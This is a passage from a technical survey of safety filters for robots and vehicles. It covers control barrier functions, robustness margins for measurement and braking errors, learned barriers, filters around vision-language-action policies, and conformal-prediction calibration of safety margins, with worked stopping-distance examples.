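Suppose the car's measured speed is 20 m/s, its measured distance from a stationary vehicle is 40 m, and γ = 0.5 per second. If the measurements are exact, the stopping-distance barrier requires 5.0 m/s² of braking. If the distance may be wrong by up to 2 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the worst case is 38 m at 20.5 m/s, which requires 5.6 m/s². The smallest measured distance at which the brakes can satisfy the inequality rises from 33.3 to 37.0 m.

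Finding the worst case at every control step can be slow for a more complicated machine. Measurement-robust barriers replace it with a bound, which Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, set out as follows. If the estimate is within a distance e of the true state, the filter enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ e(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖),

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h change with the state. The last term can make the inequality unsolvable, because a stronger input also needs a larger margin. For the car, L_g h is −v/6 and L₃ is 1/6, so at measured speeds below e, braking harder costs more margin than it gains. At such speeds the filter cannot even be sure that the car is moving forwards. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that for this reason some systems have a control barrier function but no measurement-robust one.

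Both methods assume that the true state lies within the stated distance of the estimate. A barrier function does not check this assumption, as Or (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*. In Or's example, a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, including the distance it covers while reacting and a 0.2 m reserve, but an occlusion leaves only 0.8 m that it can rely on, so it should not proceed. A filter will still let the command through if the robot's map is out of date and shows a clear aisle.

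### Errors in the barrier

Designers train neural barriers when the state has too many variables for a grid or a polynomial certificate. The filter can compute the network's gradient exactly. However, the set where the network's output h is positive may include unsafe states, and the barrier inequality may have no solution at some states in that set.

Raising the level addresses the first doubt. If h never exceeds some number q at an unsafe state, the designer can use h − q as the barrier, which leaves only states with h ≥ q in the safe set. If h can equal q at an unsafe state, the level has to be slightly higher than q. With a linear α, the inequality becomes h' ≥ −γh + γq, so raising the level has the same effect as a constant margin of γq. It doesn't address the second doubt, because the actuators now have to keep the system inside a different boundary, and the designer has to check feasibility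 there.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, build margins into the training. They penalise the network unless its output is far enough above zero at the recorded safe states and far enough below zero at the unsafe ones. Another penalty applies unless the recorded safe inputs satisfy the barrier inequality by a margin. If no recorded trajectories are safe to repeat or extend, the network must also work at states that the data do not cover. They therefore lower its output at the states a learned model predicts for randomly chosen inputs, which makes the filter favour states that the data cover.

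All these margins are imposed through penalties on recorded data, and Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge that learned filters lack the guarantees of verified ones. Proving such guarantees would require a limit on how fast the network's output can change between recorded states, and recordings dense enough for the margins to cover the gaps. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

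The shape of a learned barrier matters as well as its sign. A classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe states may have a nearly flat output until just before the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a barrier built from such a classifier gives the safety filter a poor signal for correcting inputs, even with a perfect model of the motion, because better and worse inputs lead to nearly the same barrier value until the state is close to the boundary.

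### When the error is larger than the margin

Input-to-state safety describes how far a machine can leave C when an error is not fully covered. Let d be the largest disturbance so far. The machine is input-to-state safe if, starting in C, it always stays in the larger set

{x : h(x) ≥ −η(d)},

where η is an increasing function with η(0) = 0. A small disturbance can then cause only a small violation. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, trace the idea to work from 2006 on controllers that must not overshoot a target. They prove that a system has this property exactly when it has a barrier function of a corresponding kind.

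*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) obtains the property by adding L_g hᵀ to a controller that is already safe. This pushes the machine inwards most strongly where the input, and hence an error in the input, has the most effect on h. In a filter, the equivalent is to tighten the inequality by κ‖L_g h‖², with κ a positive number. An input error of size d can lower h' by at most ‖L_g h‖d, so with a linear α

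h' ≥ −γh + κ‖L_g h‖² − ‖L_g h‖d ≥ −γh − d²/(4κ).

The second step holds because κy² − yd is smallest at y = d/(2κ). By the comparison argument used for the barrier theorem, h cannot fall below −d²/(4κγ). The designer needs to know d only to calculate how large the violation could be, not to build the filter.

With γ = 0.5, κ = 0.25 and a braking error of 1 m/s², the bound for the car is −2 m, provided the brakes can always supply the deceleration the tightened inequality requires. Doubling the error lowers the bound to −8 m. Since h is a distance here, a designer who wants to rule out contact has to add 2 m or 8 m respectively to the required gap.

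The quadratic term alone generally does not keep the machine in C itself, however small the error. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a linear term, tightening the condition by κ₁‖L_g h‖ + κ₂‖L_g h‖². The machine then stays in C for input errors up to κ₁, and for a larger error d, h cannot fall below −(d − κ₁)²/(4κ₂γ). The two terms also protect against small estimation errors, which have the same effect as input errors because the filter calculates the right input for the wrong state. If the terms are very large, however, the controller reacts violently to small changes in the estimate.

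In one of their simulations, a robot follows a winding path that leaves a corridor, while a deliberately misleading estimate places the robot further inside the corridor than it is. At an estimation error of 0.1, the robot left the corridor both with an ordinary barrier filter and with the quadratic term alone. With both coefficients set to 2 it stayed inside, but at an error of 0.1 it kept close to the centre line and barely followed the path.

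### Paying for the margin with braking

With unlimited inputs, margins of this kind never make a single constraint infeasible, but a car's brakes are limited. On the boundary of the stopping-distance set, full braking only just holds h' at zero. If the brakes may deliver up to d less than commanded, the tightened inequality asks for

h' ≥ (v/6)d,

where h' is calculated from the commanded braking. No permitted command achieves this at any positive speed, however small d is. Leaving out the margin is no solution either. A car that starts on the boundary at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver only 5 m/s² hits the stationary vehicle at 8.2 m/s.

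Keeping the barrier and declaring safe only the states where the tightened program has a solution does not guarantee safety, because a car can leave that set even under full braking. The set contains the states with h ≥ vd/(6γ). With γ = 1 per second and an error of 1 m/s², it includes a car at 20 m/s with 36.7 m to go. The program returns full braking there but has no solution immediately afterwards, because a car that decelerates at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop.

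The designer has to rebuild the barrier with the braking that remains, as in the cautious version calculated with 4 m/s²:

h = D − v²/(2(6 − d)).

Full braking now keeps h from falling even in the worst case, so the tightened inequality has a solution throughout the new set for every gain. The price is distance, and it rises faster than the error, because d reduces the denominator. Perception errors add to it:

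| Errors covered | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3 m |
| Distance 2 m, speed 0.5 m/s | 37.0 m |
| Braking 1 m/s² | 40.0 m |
| Braking 1 m/s², distance 2 m, speed 0.5 m/s | 44.0 m |
| Braking 2 m/s² | 50.0 m |

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026) show in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* that the input limits allow a quadratic margin κ‖L_g h‖² if and only if it is no larger than the best-input reserve b. For the car at 20 m/s with the original barrier and γ = 0.5, κ can be at most 0.30 at a distance of 40 m and 0.12 at 36 m. At 33.3 m there is no reserve, and the paper's method excludes such states.

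One method shrinks the margin term κ as the barrier value h grows, which makes the filter less conservative far from danger. The margin is then largest at the boundary, where the actuators often have the least spare capacity. To choose how κ varies, the method checks the test at a finite number of sampled states and adds an allowance for the states between them.

In the simulation, a car follows another that brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s to a standstill. The following car can brake at up to 6 m/s², but a constant disturbance of 1.2 m/s² pushes it forwards. The new filter stayed within the limits and kept the cars apart, whereas an earlier design with hand-picked parameters could exceed the limits.

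The claim that the margin is valid throughout the safe set is less convincing. The calculation assumes that h changes by at most 0.2 per unit of state, but h includes the distance, so it changes by 1 per metre. The calculation also requires a sample within 0.1 of every state, and 2,000 samples are too few for that over a range of 60 m in distance and 20 m/s in each car's speed. The result therefore supports the filter only in that manoeuvre.

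### Barriers as training rewards

Instead of filtering a policy's commands, a designer can penalise the policy during training whenever it violates the barrier inequality. Kim compared the two approaches on a simulated robot that moves through a crowd and chooses a new velocity every 0.1 seconds. One policy had an ordinary reward and the other an additional barrier penalty. Each ran with and without the same filter, for 500 episodes per condition. With 20 moving obstacles, the shares of episodes with a collision were:

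| Training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier penalty added | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter made a larger difference than the penalty. Without the filter, the penalty made a difference of 3.8 points, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so chance could explain it. Even with the filter, about one episode in ten ended in a collision. Kim attributes these collisions to constraints that conflict under the speed limit and to the time between control steps.

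In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) found the reward even less useful. Their robot had to reach a goal in a 1.5 m square with one obstacle. With a barrier-based reward alone, it learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. With a filter active during training, it learned to reach the goal, but it drove straight through the obstacle once they removed the filter. The filter had prevented every collision the policy might have learned from.

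A third version blended the policy's command with the filter's and gradually reduced the filter's share. This policy learned both tasks and did well without the filter at the end of training. The test on a real four-wheeled robot included only ten runs of one policy from each method. Still, the filtered policy's behaviour suggests that an untrusted policy is acceptable only while the filter is running.

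### Filters around vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs motions for a robot arm. Retraining one for safety is expensive, so a separate filter is attractive. But the filter needs the obstacles' positions, which the policy does not output.

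*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second learned system to find obstacles. A vision-language model uses the instruction to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates it in the image, and depth cameras turn that region into a 3D point cloud. The software discards the farthest 20 per cent of the points as probable outliers, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. The robot's hand is also represented by an ellipsoid, and the barrier h is the distance between the two. The filter corrects the hand's commanded velocity with γ = 10 per second. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, under 2 per cent of a control cycle.

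They tested the filter on π0.5, an existing policy, in 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects as obstacles. These are the results when the policy controlled both the position and the orientation of the hand:

| Task group | Collision-free, policy alone | Collision-free, filtered | Task completed, policy alone | Task completed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
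| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

An episode with a collision could still count as completed. The filter often helped with the task, because the unfiltered arm knocked over obstacles that then hid or blocked the target, but in the long tasks it reduced the completion rate. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusual heights, where it behaves erratically and may not find its way back.

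Nearly a third of the filtered episodes still had a collision, despite the design's safety theorem. Infeasibility is an unlikely cause, since the model of the hand has no drift and a stationary hand stays clear of a stationary obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. An ellipsoid fitted after discarding a fifth of the points may not do so. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation, excessive filtering of the points, and contact by the arm's other links, which the barrier does not cover. A designer could enlarge the ellipsoid by a bound on the localisation error, but a larger ellipsoid does not help if the system has picked the wrong object. Hu and colleagues also ran two tasks on a real arm and report that the filter avoided obstacles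 that the policy alone hit, but they give no success rates.

Later work addresses several of these weaknesses. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend protection from the hand to the rest of the robot. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with arms that stay safe but get stuck because the nearest safe motion may not lead around the obstacle. It keeps the barrier inequality as a hard constraint and adds a preference for motions that follow a route past the obstacle and back to the task.

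Many of these policies output a short sequence of motions at a time, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects the whole sequence at once. In a real-robot test, the arm went around a bottle and finished its task. The filter includes a slack variable, so the barrier theorem applies only while the slack is zero.

*VLA-Stem* (2026) uses an ellipsoid-based barrier filter as a baseline for its learned safety mechanism, and notes that such a filter reacts to the present geometry without predicting how obstacles will move. For each task and scenario, it tunes the gain, the ellipsoid sizes and the weights of the quadratic program on validation episodes, and keeps the settings with the most collision-free successes. This tuning makes the baseline strong, but it provides no stated probability that the ellipsoids are large enough.

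## Choosing the margin by conformal prediction

Each margin so far has depended on a number that someone had to supply, such as a largest error of 0.2 mm/s in the velocity of the instrument's tip. A learned model does not come with such a number. Engineers can measure its errors on recorded runs, but a new run may produce a larger error. Conformal prediction turns the recorded errors into a margin r that a new error exceeds with probability at most ε, for any model and any distribution of errors.

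### Ranking a new error among old ones

The method assumes that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Errors from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, since no card comes up twice. If a car's brakes wear over the course of the runs, its errors are not exchangeable, because the later ones tend to be larger.

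In split conformal prediction, engineers divide their data into two parts. They train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration data, out of the training. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so errors measured on the training data would be too small. For each of the n calibration samples they compute a score, which is larger the worse the prediction was. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take as r the one with rank

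k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, k is 90, so the margin r is the 90th smallest score. Adding the new score makes a list of 100. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 100 places in increasing order. It is no larger than r exactly when it takes one of the first 90, so the probability is 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − ε, and ties can only raise it. A poor model produces larger scores and therefore a larger margin, but the probability stays the same.

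If k is greater than n, no score has that rank and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires (1 − ε)(n + 1) ≤ n, which is the same as

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

This means 9 samples for ε = 0.1, 99 for ε = 0.01, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million. If each sample is a five-second run, the 999,999 samples take 58 days of continuous recording. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, a few thousand runs contain almost no information about one-in-a-million events.

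### One score for each run

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, apply the method to learned equations of motion. Let Δ(t) be the difference between the true rate of change of the state and the predicted one at time t. The score of a run of length T is the largest error that occurs in it:

S = max of ‖Δ(t)‖ over all t from 0 to T.

The barrier theorem requires the inequality to hold throughout the run, so each score has to cover a whole run. Suppose each score were instead the error at one random moment in a five-second run, with the filter updating 200 times a second. To keep the chance of any error above r to 5 per cent by adding up the chances for the 1,000 updates, the designer would have to limit each to 0.005 per cent. That would take at least 19,999 samples, whereas 19 runs are enough with one score per run.

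The sample size n is the number of runs, and recording more than 1,000 errors in each run would not increase it. Successive errors within a run resemble one another much more than they resemble errors from a new run, so errors from the old and new runs are not exchangeable.

The score is also harder to measure than a position error, because computing it requires the true rate of change of the state. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume noise-free recordings. A recording also captures only separate moments, and the largest error may fall between two of them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute an upper bound on the score from sampled data.

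### From the margin to a safety guarantee

The filter enforces the inequality already used for errors in the equations of motion, tightened by ‖∇h‖r. For the true motion, this gives

h' ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖(r − ‖Δ‖).

In a run whose largest error is at most r, the last term is never negative. Then h' ≥ −γh holds throughout, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) follows as before. Such a run has a probability of at least 1 − ε, so

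P(the state stays in C from time 0 to T) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose engineers record 99 runs of the surgical instrument, each 30 seconds long, and the 90th smallest score is 0.2 mm/s. If the filter uses 0.2 mm/s as its margin, the tip stays outside the protected sphere for the next 30 seconds with probability at least 90 per cent.

The guarantee covers starting states in C that come from the same distribution as those in the calibration runs. The new run's score must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which is doubtful if the new margin changes how the machine moves. In addition, h must still be a valid barrier with the calibrated margin, because a larger margin requires more from the actuators.

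Hsu and Tsukamoto impose the last condition for every margin the calibration could have produced, since the probability is an average over all possible calibration sets. If the actuators can handle only margins up to some limit, calibration sets that produce larger margins count as failures. A designer who finds r too large also cannot keep recording new data until a smaller value comes out, because this would select calibration sets in which the errors happened to be small, and the probability of 1 − ε does not apply to those.

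The machine may leave C less often than ε suggests. An error above r can make the machine leave C only if it pushes the machine towards the boundary when the filter has no slack. The theorem does not account for this, because its score measures only the size of the largest error.

### Average and fixed calibration sets

The probability of 1 − ε is a marginal guarantee, meaning it averages over both the calibration data and the new run. An engineer has only one calibration set. Once it is collected, r is fixed, and the probability that a new score stays within r may be above or below 1 − ε.

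Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, worked out in 2012 how this probability varies between calibration sets. For independent runs and scores without ties, it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 99 and ε = 0.1, the distribution has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the probability is below 90 per cent for 46 per cent of calibration sets. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

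A calibration-conditional guarantee limits this risk with a second probability, δ. It states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set produces a margin that a new score exceeds with probability at most ε. The designer obtains it by choosing a higher rank. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, use a simple formula that replaces ε with the stricter level

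ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this level is 0.052, which selects the 948th score (or the 949th if one adds an infinite score to the list, as they do). The marginal guarantee needs only the 901st. The formula is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because by the beta distribution the 922nd score gives the same guarantee as the 948th.

The difference matters more when ε is small. The formula gives a finite margin only if the stricter level is positive, and for ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01 that takes more than two trillion runs. The exact calculation is much less demanding. If the designer uses the largest of n scores, the margin is too small only when all n runs happen to stay below the level that a new run exceeds with probability ε. The chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so n has to be large enough to bring it down to δ:

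| ε | Runs needed, marginal guarantee | Runs needed, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | about 4.6 million |

With these minimum numbers of runs, the margin is the largest recorded score, so one unusual run can make it much larger than necessary.

### What the probability leaves out

The conformal guarantee of safety with probability 1 − ε applies to a randomly drawn starting state, whereas the barrier theorem with a known error bound covers every starting state in C. A machine that always fails from one state can still satisfy the conformal guarantee if that state and others like it rarely come up. An operator who knows the current state therefore cannot treat 1 − ε as the probability of staying safe from that state.

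The guarantee also ends at time T. If runs last five seconds, an hour contains 720 periods of that length. With ε = 0.05, the error would exceed the margin in 36 of them on average if each carried the full 5 per cent risk. To cover an hour with one guarantee, the designer has to calibrate on at least 19 runs of an hour each.

The guarantee also may not protect the car in rare conditions. Suppose that one drive in fifty takes place on ice, where the model overestimates the car's braking by 4 m/s², and that on all other drives it overestimates it by at most 0.2 m/s². With 1,000 calibration runs and ε = 0.05, about 20 runs will be icy, fewer than the 49 whose scores lie above the chosen rank, so the margin will almost certainly be 0.2 m/s² or less. The guarantee would still hold even if every drive on ice ended in a collision. The designer can obtain a separate guarantee for icy drives by calibrating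 on icy runs alone. At the same ε, this requires at least 19 icy runs, or about 950 drives if nobody seeks out ice.

### Margins for learned dynamics

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested their margins in four simulations. They learned each set of equations by sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a list of candidates such as powers of the state variables. Two of the tests concern stability and use a control Lyapunov function with the same kind of margin, and the other two concern safety:

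| System | Purpose | Run length | ε | Margin r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Stability | 5 s | 0.1 | 0.196 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Stability | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Safety | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Steered car and obstacle | Safety | 10 s | 0.1 | 0.554 |

In the cruise-control test, a car with a desired speed of 20 m/s follows another travelling at 15 m/s. The barrier h = D − v sets a headway of one second, and γ is 2 per second. The gradient of h has length √2, so the inequality tightens by 0.144 m/s. On the boundary, this requires 0.144 m/s² of extra braking, which has the same effect as keeping 7 cm more distance, so the margin makes the filter only slightly more conservative here. Hsu and Tsukamoto simulated 30 runs from different starting states. The filter with the margin kept the car in C, while the ordinary filter let h fall below zero.

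Thirty successful runs are weak evidence for a 95 per cent probability of success. If the true failure probability were 5 per cent, all 30 runs would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore depends much more on the theorem and its assumptions than on the test. The paper does not state the number of calibration runs. The simulation puts no limit on engine force, so the tightened inequality can be solved with any margin. A real car with limited brakes would need a further check that the inequality can still be solved.

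The steered car moves at a constant 1 m/s towards a target behind an obstacle with a radius of 2 m, and the controller sets only its rate of turn. The margin of 0.554 is large for this car because the learned model describes the car's motion poorly. Hsu and Tsukamoto trained a neural barrier that accounts for this margin, and they penalised it wherever the tightened inequality had no solution. The car reached the target without a collision, whereas a neural barrier without the margin led to collisions.

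A trained barrier of this kind may violate the inequality at some states, so the theorem does not yet apply. Hsu and Tsukamoto address this with a second calibration. Let ρ be the amount by which the inequality falls short at a state. They record new runs with the filter in place, take the largest ρ in each run as its score, and compute a second bound q with failure probability ε₂. With probability at least 1 − ε − ε₂,

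h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) − (q/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

The two failure probabilities add because either bound may fail. The result resembles the earlier bound for slack variables, and it guarantees safety only if its right side stays at zero or above. A car that starts close to the boundary may not meet that condition.

### Checking a neural barrier

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CP-NCBF*, assume that the equations of motion are known and use conformal prediction to test a neural barrier. They draw states at random from the whole state space and give each one a score that shows how badly the barrier fails there. The score is the largest of these amounts:

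- how far h lies below zero, if the state belongs to a region known to be safe
- how far h lies above a value just below zero, if the state belongs to a region known to be unsafe
- how far h' falls short of −α(h) under the filter's input.

If no permitted input satisfies the barrier inequality at a state, the last amount is positive, so the test also checks the feasibility assumption at the sampled states.

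The software sorts the scores and picks the one at the chosen rank, as before. If that score is zero or less, the barrier passes. Otherwise, Tayal and colleagues retrain the network to satisfy all the conditions with that score as an extra margin, then test it again. A barrier that passes satisfies the conditions on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the state space, with confidence 1 − δ over the random draw of calibration data. This confidence applies to a single test, so if a designer retrains and tests up to ten times until the barrier passes, the chance of accepting one that falls short of that fraction could be as high as 10δ.

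The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, 4,603 sampled states without a violation are enough whether the system has three state variables or eight. Checking each state requires a short calculation instead of a run on a real machine.

Tayal and colleagues compared their conformal method with an earlier one that relies on dense sampling and a limit on how fast the network's output can change. For a ground vehicle with three state variables, both methods produced safe sets that excluded the obstacle, while an unverified network's safe set overlapped it. The conformal method, at a level of 99.9 per cent, certified a larger safe set than the earlier one. It also worked for an aerial vehicle with six state variables and a simulated four-legged robot with eight, whereas the earlier method was practical only for systems with up to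 five. In the aerial test, raising the level from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent made the safe set smaller. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the observed safety rates were close to the guaranteed levels.

This agreement is encouraging, but the theorem does not imply it, because the theorem covers a fraction of the state space rather than a fraction of runs. In the ground-vehicle test, positions lie in a square of side 4 around an obstacle of side 0.4. A region covering 0.1 per cent of the state space could be a patch of side about 0.13 next to the obstacle, at all headings. Very few random states fall in that patch, but every vehicle that passes the obstacle on that side may drive through it. A safety filter makes this more likely, since it often holds the machine close to the boundary of the safe set. To give a guarantee about runs, the margin would have to be calibrated with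 scores computed from whole runs.

### Switching thresholds for learned filters

Some safety filters switch to a learned emergency controller instead of correcting the proposed input. In these filters, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning approximates the value function V of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The filter lets the nominal controller act while V is positive at the predicted next state. Designers usually add a threshold and choose it by intuition. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) computes the threshold from data.

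Their score for a state is the amount by which the network overestimates safety. They let the emergency controller drive from that state in simulation and compare the value it achieves with the network's prediction. If the prediction was too low, the score is zero. They use 10,000 calibration states, each from a different run, because states from the same run would not be exchangeable with a new state. The filter then switches to the emergency controller when the predicted value is at or below the conformal bound.

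The test was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with ten state variables. A car passes a vehicle ahead of it while another approaches from the opposite direction, and it must neither collide nor leave the road. The nominal controller ignores the other vehicles. Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, and ran 50 trials with each at ε = 0.06:

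| Filter | Threshold | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, safest chosen at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, one kept until the danger passes | – | 6% |

All the filters helped, but the networks with larger thresholds had more violations. A large threshold indicates that the network often overestimates safety. Tabbara and colleagues also suspect that a large threshold activates the emergency controller in situations it was not trained on.

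The combined filter switches to an emergency controller only if all five networks predict danger, and then uses the network with the highest calibrated value. Tabbara and colleagues describe it as matching the best single network, although the table shows two violations for the combined filter and one for that network, a difference that means little with 50 trials. In practice, the combined filter helps because nobody has to know in advance which network is the bad one. However, its guarantee is weaker than that of each network. Each network's bound can fail with probability up to 6 per cent, so the combined filter could rely on a failed bound in up to 30 per cent of cases.

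For this reason, and because the new thresholds change which states the car visits, Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage. They run the finished filter from N randomly drawn starting states and count the runs with a violation, m. The uncertainty about the true probability of a safe run then follows a beta distribution with parameters N − m and m + 1. This amounts to the classical test for a proportion. If the 50 trials of the combined filter served as such a test, the two violations would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability of at most 12 per cent.

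The second stage needs no barrier theorem, margin or error model, because it counts the failures of the finished system directly. But it can only accept or reject a filter, whereas the conformal margin sets how cautious the filter is at each moment, so a designer has reason to use both.

### Worst-case and Gaussian-process bounds

Robust control traditionally uses a worst-case bound, which the model error does not exceed at any state or input in the domain. If this bound is known, the barrier theorem covers every starting state and has no time limit or failure probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the bound is usually unknown and that estimates from data tend to be too low. A worst-case bound can also require long stopping distances. In the example with ice, the worst-case error of 4 m/s² leaves only 2 m/s² of dependable braking, so a car at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop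 for a stationary vehicle. The conformal margin of 0.2 m/s² reduces the required distance to 34.5 m because it leaves the icy drives unprotected.

Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method for learning functions, gives a bound on the model error that varies with the state. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the error should be at neighbouring states. The method then estimates the error at each state and gives a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near recorded data and large far from them. Under suitable conditions, the true error lies within a fixed multiple of σ(x) of the estimate at every state of a bounded domain simultaneously, with a chosen probability. This bound does not depend on how the controller behaves or how long it runs, so it supports a stronger safety guarantee than conformal prediction.

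The weak point of this method is that the kernel must suit the true error function and the designer must know a limit on that function's complexity. The recorded data cannot confirm that limit. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the function, only about how the runs are drawn, which engineers can partly control when they plan the recordings.

The two methods can also be combined. Let Δ be the error that remains after correcting the model with the estimate. If the score is the largest value of ‖Δ‖/σ(x) in a run, the conformal margin becomes rσ(x), so the filter is more conservative where data are scarce. The probability of 1 − ε holds even if the kernel was badly chosen, although the margin may then be larger than necessary.

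## When the margin changes the behaviour it was calibrated on

Conformal prediction's 1 − ε probability guarantee holds only if the error in the new run is exchangeable with the recorded errors. But a filter with the calibrated margin sends the machine different inputs than the controller used for the recordings did, so the machine visits different states, where the model may be worse. The calibration therefore causes a distribution shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a circular dependence. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines the states and inputs of each run, and these determine the errors from which the designer computes the margin.

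In mild cases the shift hardly matters. Suppose a car's brakes always deliver 10 per cent less than commanded, and the learned model doesn't include this. In the calibration runs the filter has no margin and commands up to 2 m/s² of braking, so the largest error is 0.2 m/s². With a margin of 0.2 m/s², the filter commands 2.2 m/s² at the same state and the error rises to 0.22 m/s², slightly more than the margin. A margin of about 0.222 m/s² is enough, because the filter then commands 2.222 m/s² and the error is a tenth of that.

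### A margin that makes a safe system unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which the shift destroys the guarantee completely. The state x is a single number, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h = x. The learned model is x' = u, but the true system obeys

x' = −(1 + x)u.

The model thus gets even the direction of the input's effect wrong. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3, each run lasts 2 time units, and the starting state x₀ is drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The true state then grows at the rate 0.3(1 + x), so every calibration run is safe.

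The model's error has size (2 + x)|u|. It is largest at the end of the run, when 1 + x has grown by a factor of e^0.6 = 1.82. The score of a run is therefore

0.3(1 + 1.82(1 + x₀)),

which lies between 0.85 and 1.39. For ε = 0.1 the margin r is the score of the run that starts at x₀ = 0.9, which is 1.34. The example uses the exact quantile of the scores, as if there were unlimited calibration data, so bad luck in the sample plays no part.

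Now the filter takes over, with γ = 0.5 and the old constant input of −0.3 as the proposal. The tightened inequality is u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. Between 0 and 1 this requires an input of at least 0.84, so the filter overrides every proposal. According to the model, this pushes the state away from the boundary. In fact the state moves towards it:

x' = −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x).

A run that starts at x = 1 takes longest to leave the safe set. Solving the equation gives its exit time as

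[ln 2 + ln(r/(r − γ))]/(r + γ) = 0.63 time units.

Every run therefore becomes unsafe well before it ends. The error also exceeds 2.5 in every run, which is nearly twice the margin that was supposed to cover it with 90 per cent probability.

The margin causes the failure. Without it, the filter would require only u ≥ −0.5x and would never apply a positive input, so x would never fall. Recalibrating on the new runs raises the margin to 2.73 and then to 6.6, and each increase pushes the state out of the safe set faster. No margin r is large enough near the boundary, because the filter applies an input of about r there and the error is about 2r.

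An engineer would probably notice a model that predicts motion in the wrong direction, so the example is little evidence of how often such failures happen. But it does prove that calibration data from one controller cannot certify another without some further assumption. This limits Hsu and Tsukamoto's result, because they compute the margin from recorded runs and then use it in a new filter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restate the theorem as holding for a controller that the designer fixes in advance and that also happens to satisfy the inequality with the margin computed from its own runs.

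### Adding an allowance for the change

The further assumption is a limit on how much the error can change when the margin changes. Let κ be a number such that, from every starting state, changing the margin from r to r' changes the score by at most κ|r' − r|. (This κ is unrelated to the coefficient of the quadratic margin term.) In the car-brake example, κ is 0.1.

Let q be the conformal quantile of the scores recorded under the current margin r. Compare each future run with the run that the current filter would have produced from the same starting state. With probability at least 1 − ε the score of that imagined run is at most q, and the score of the real one can be higher by at most κ|r' − r|. A new margin r' therefore covers its own errors if

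r' ≥ q + κ|r' − r|.

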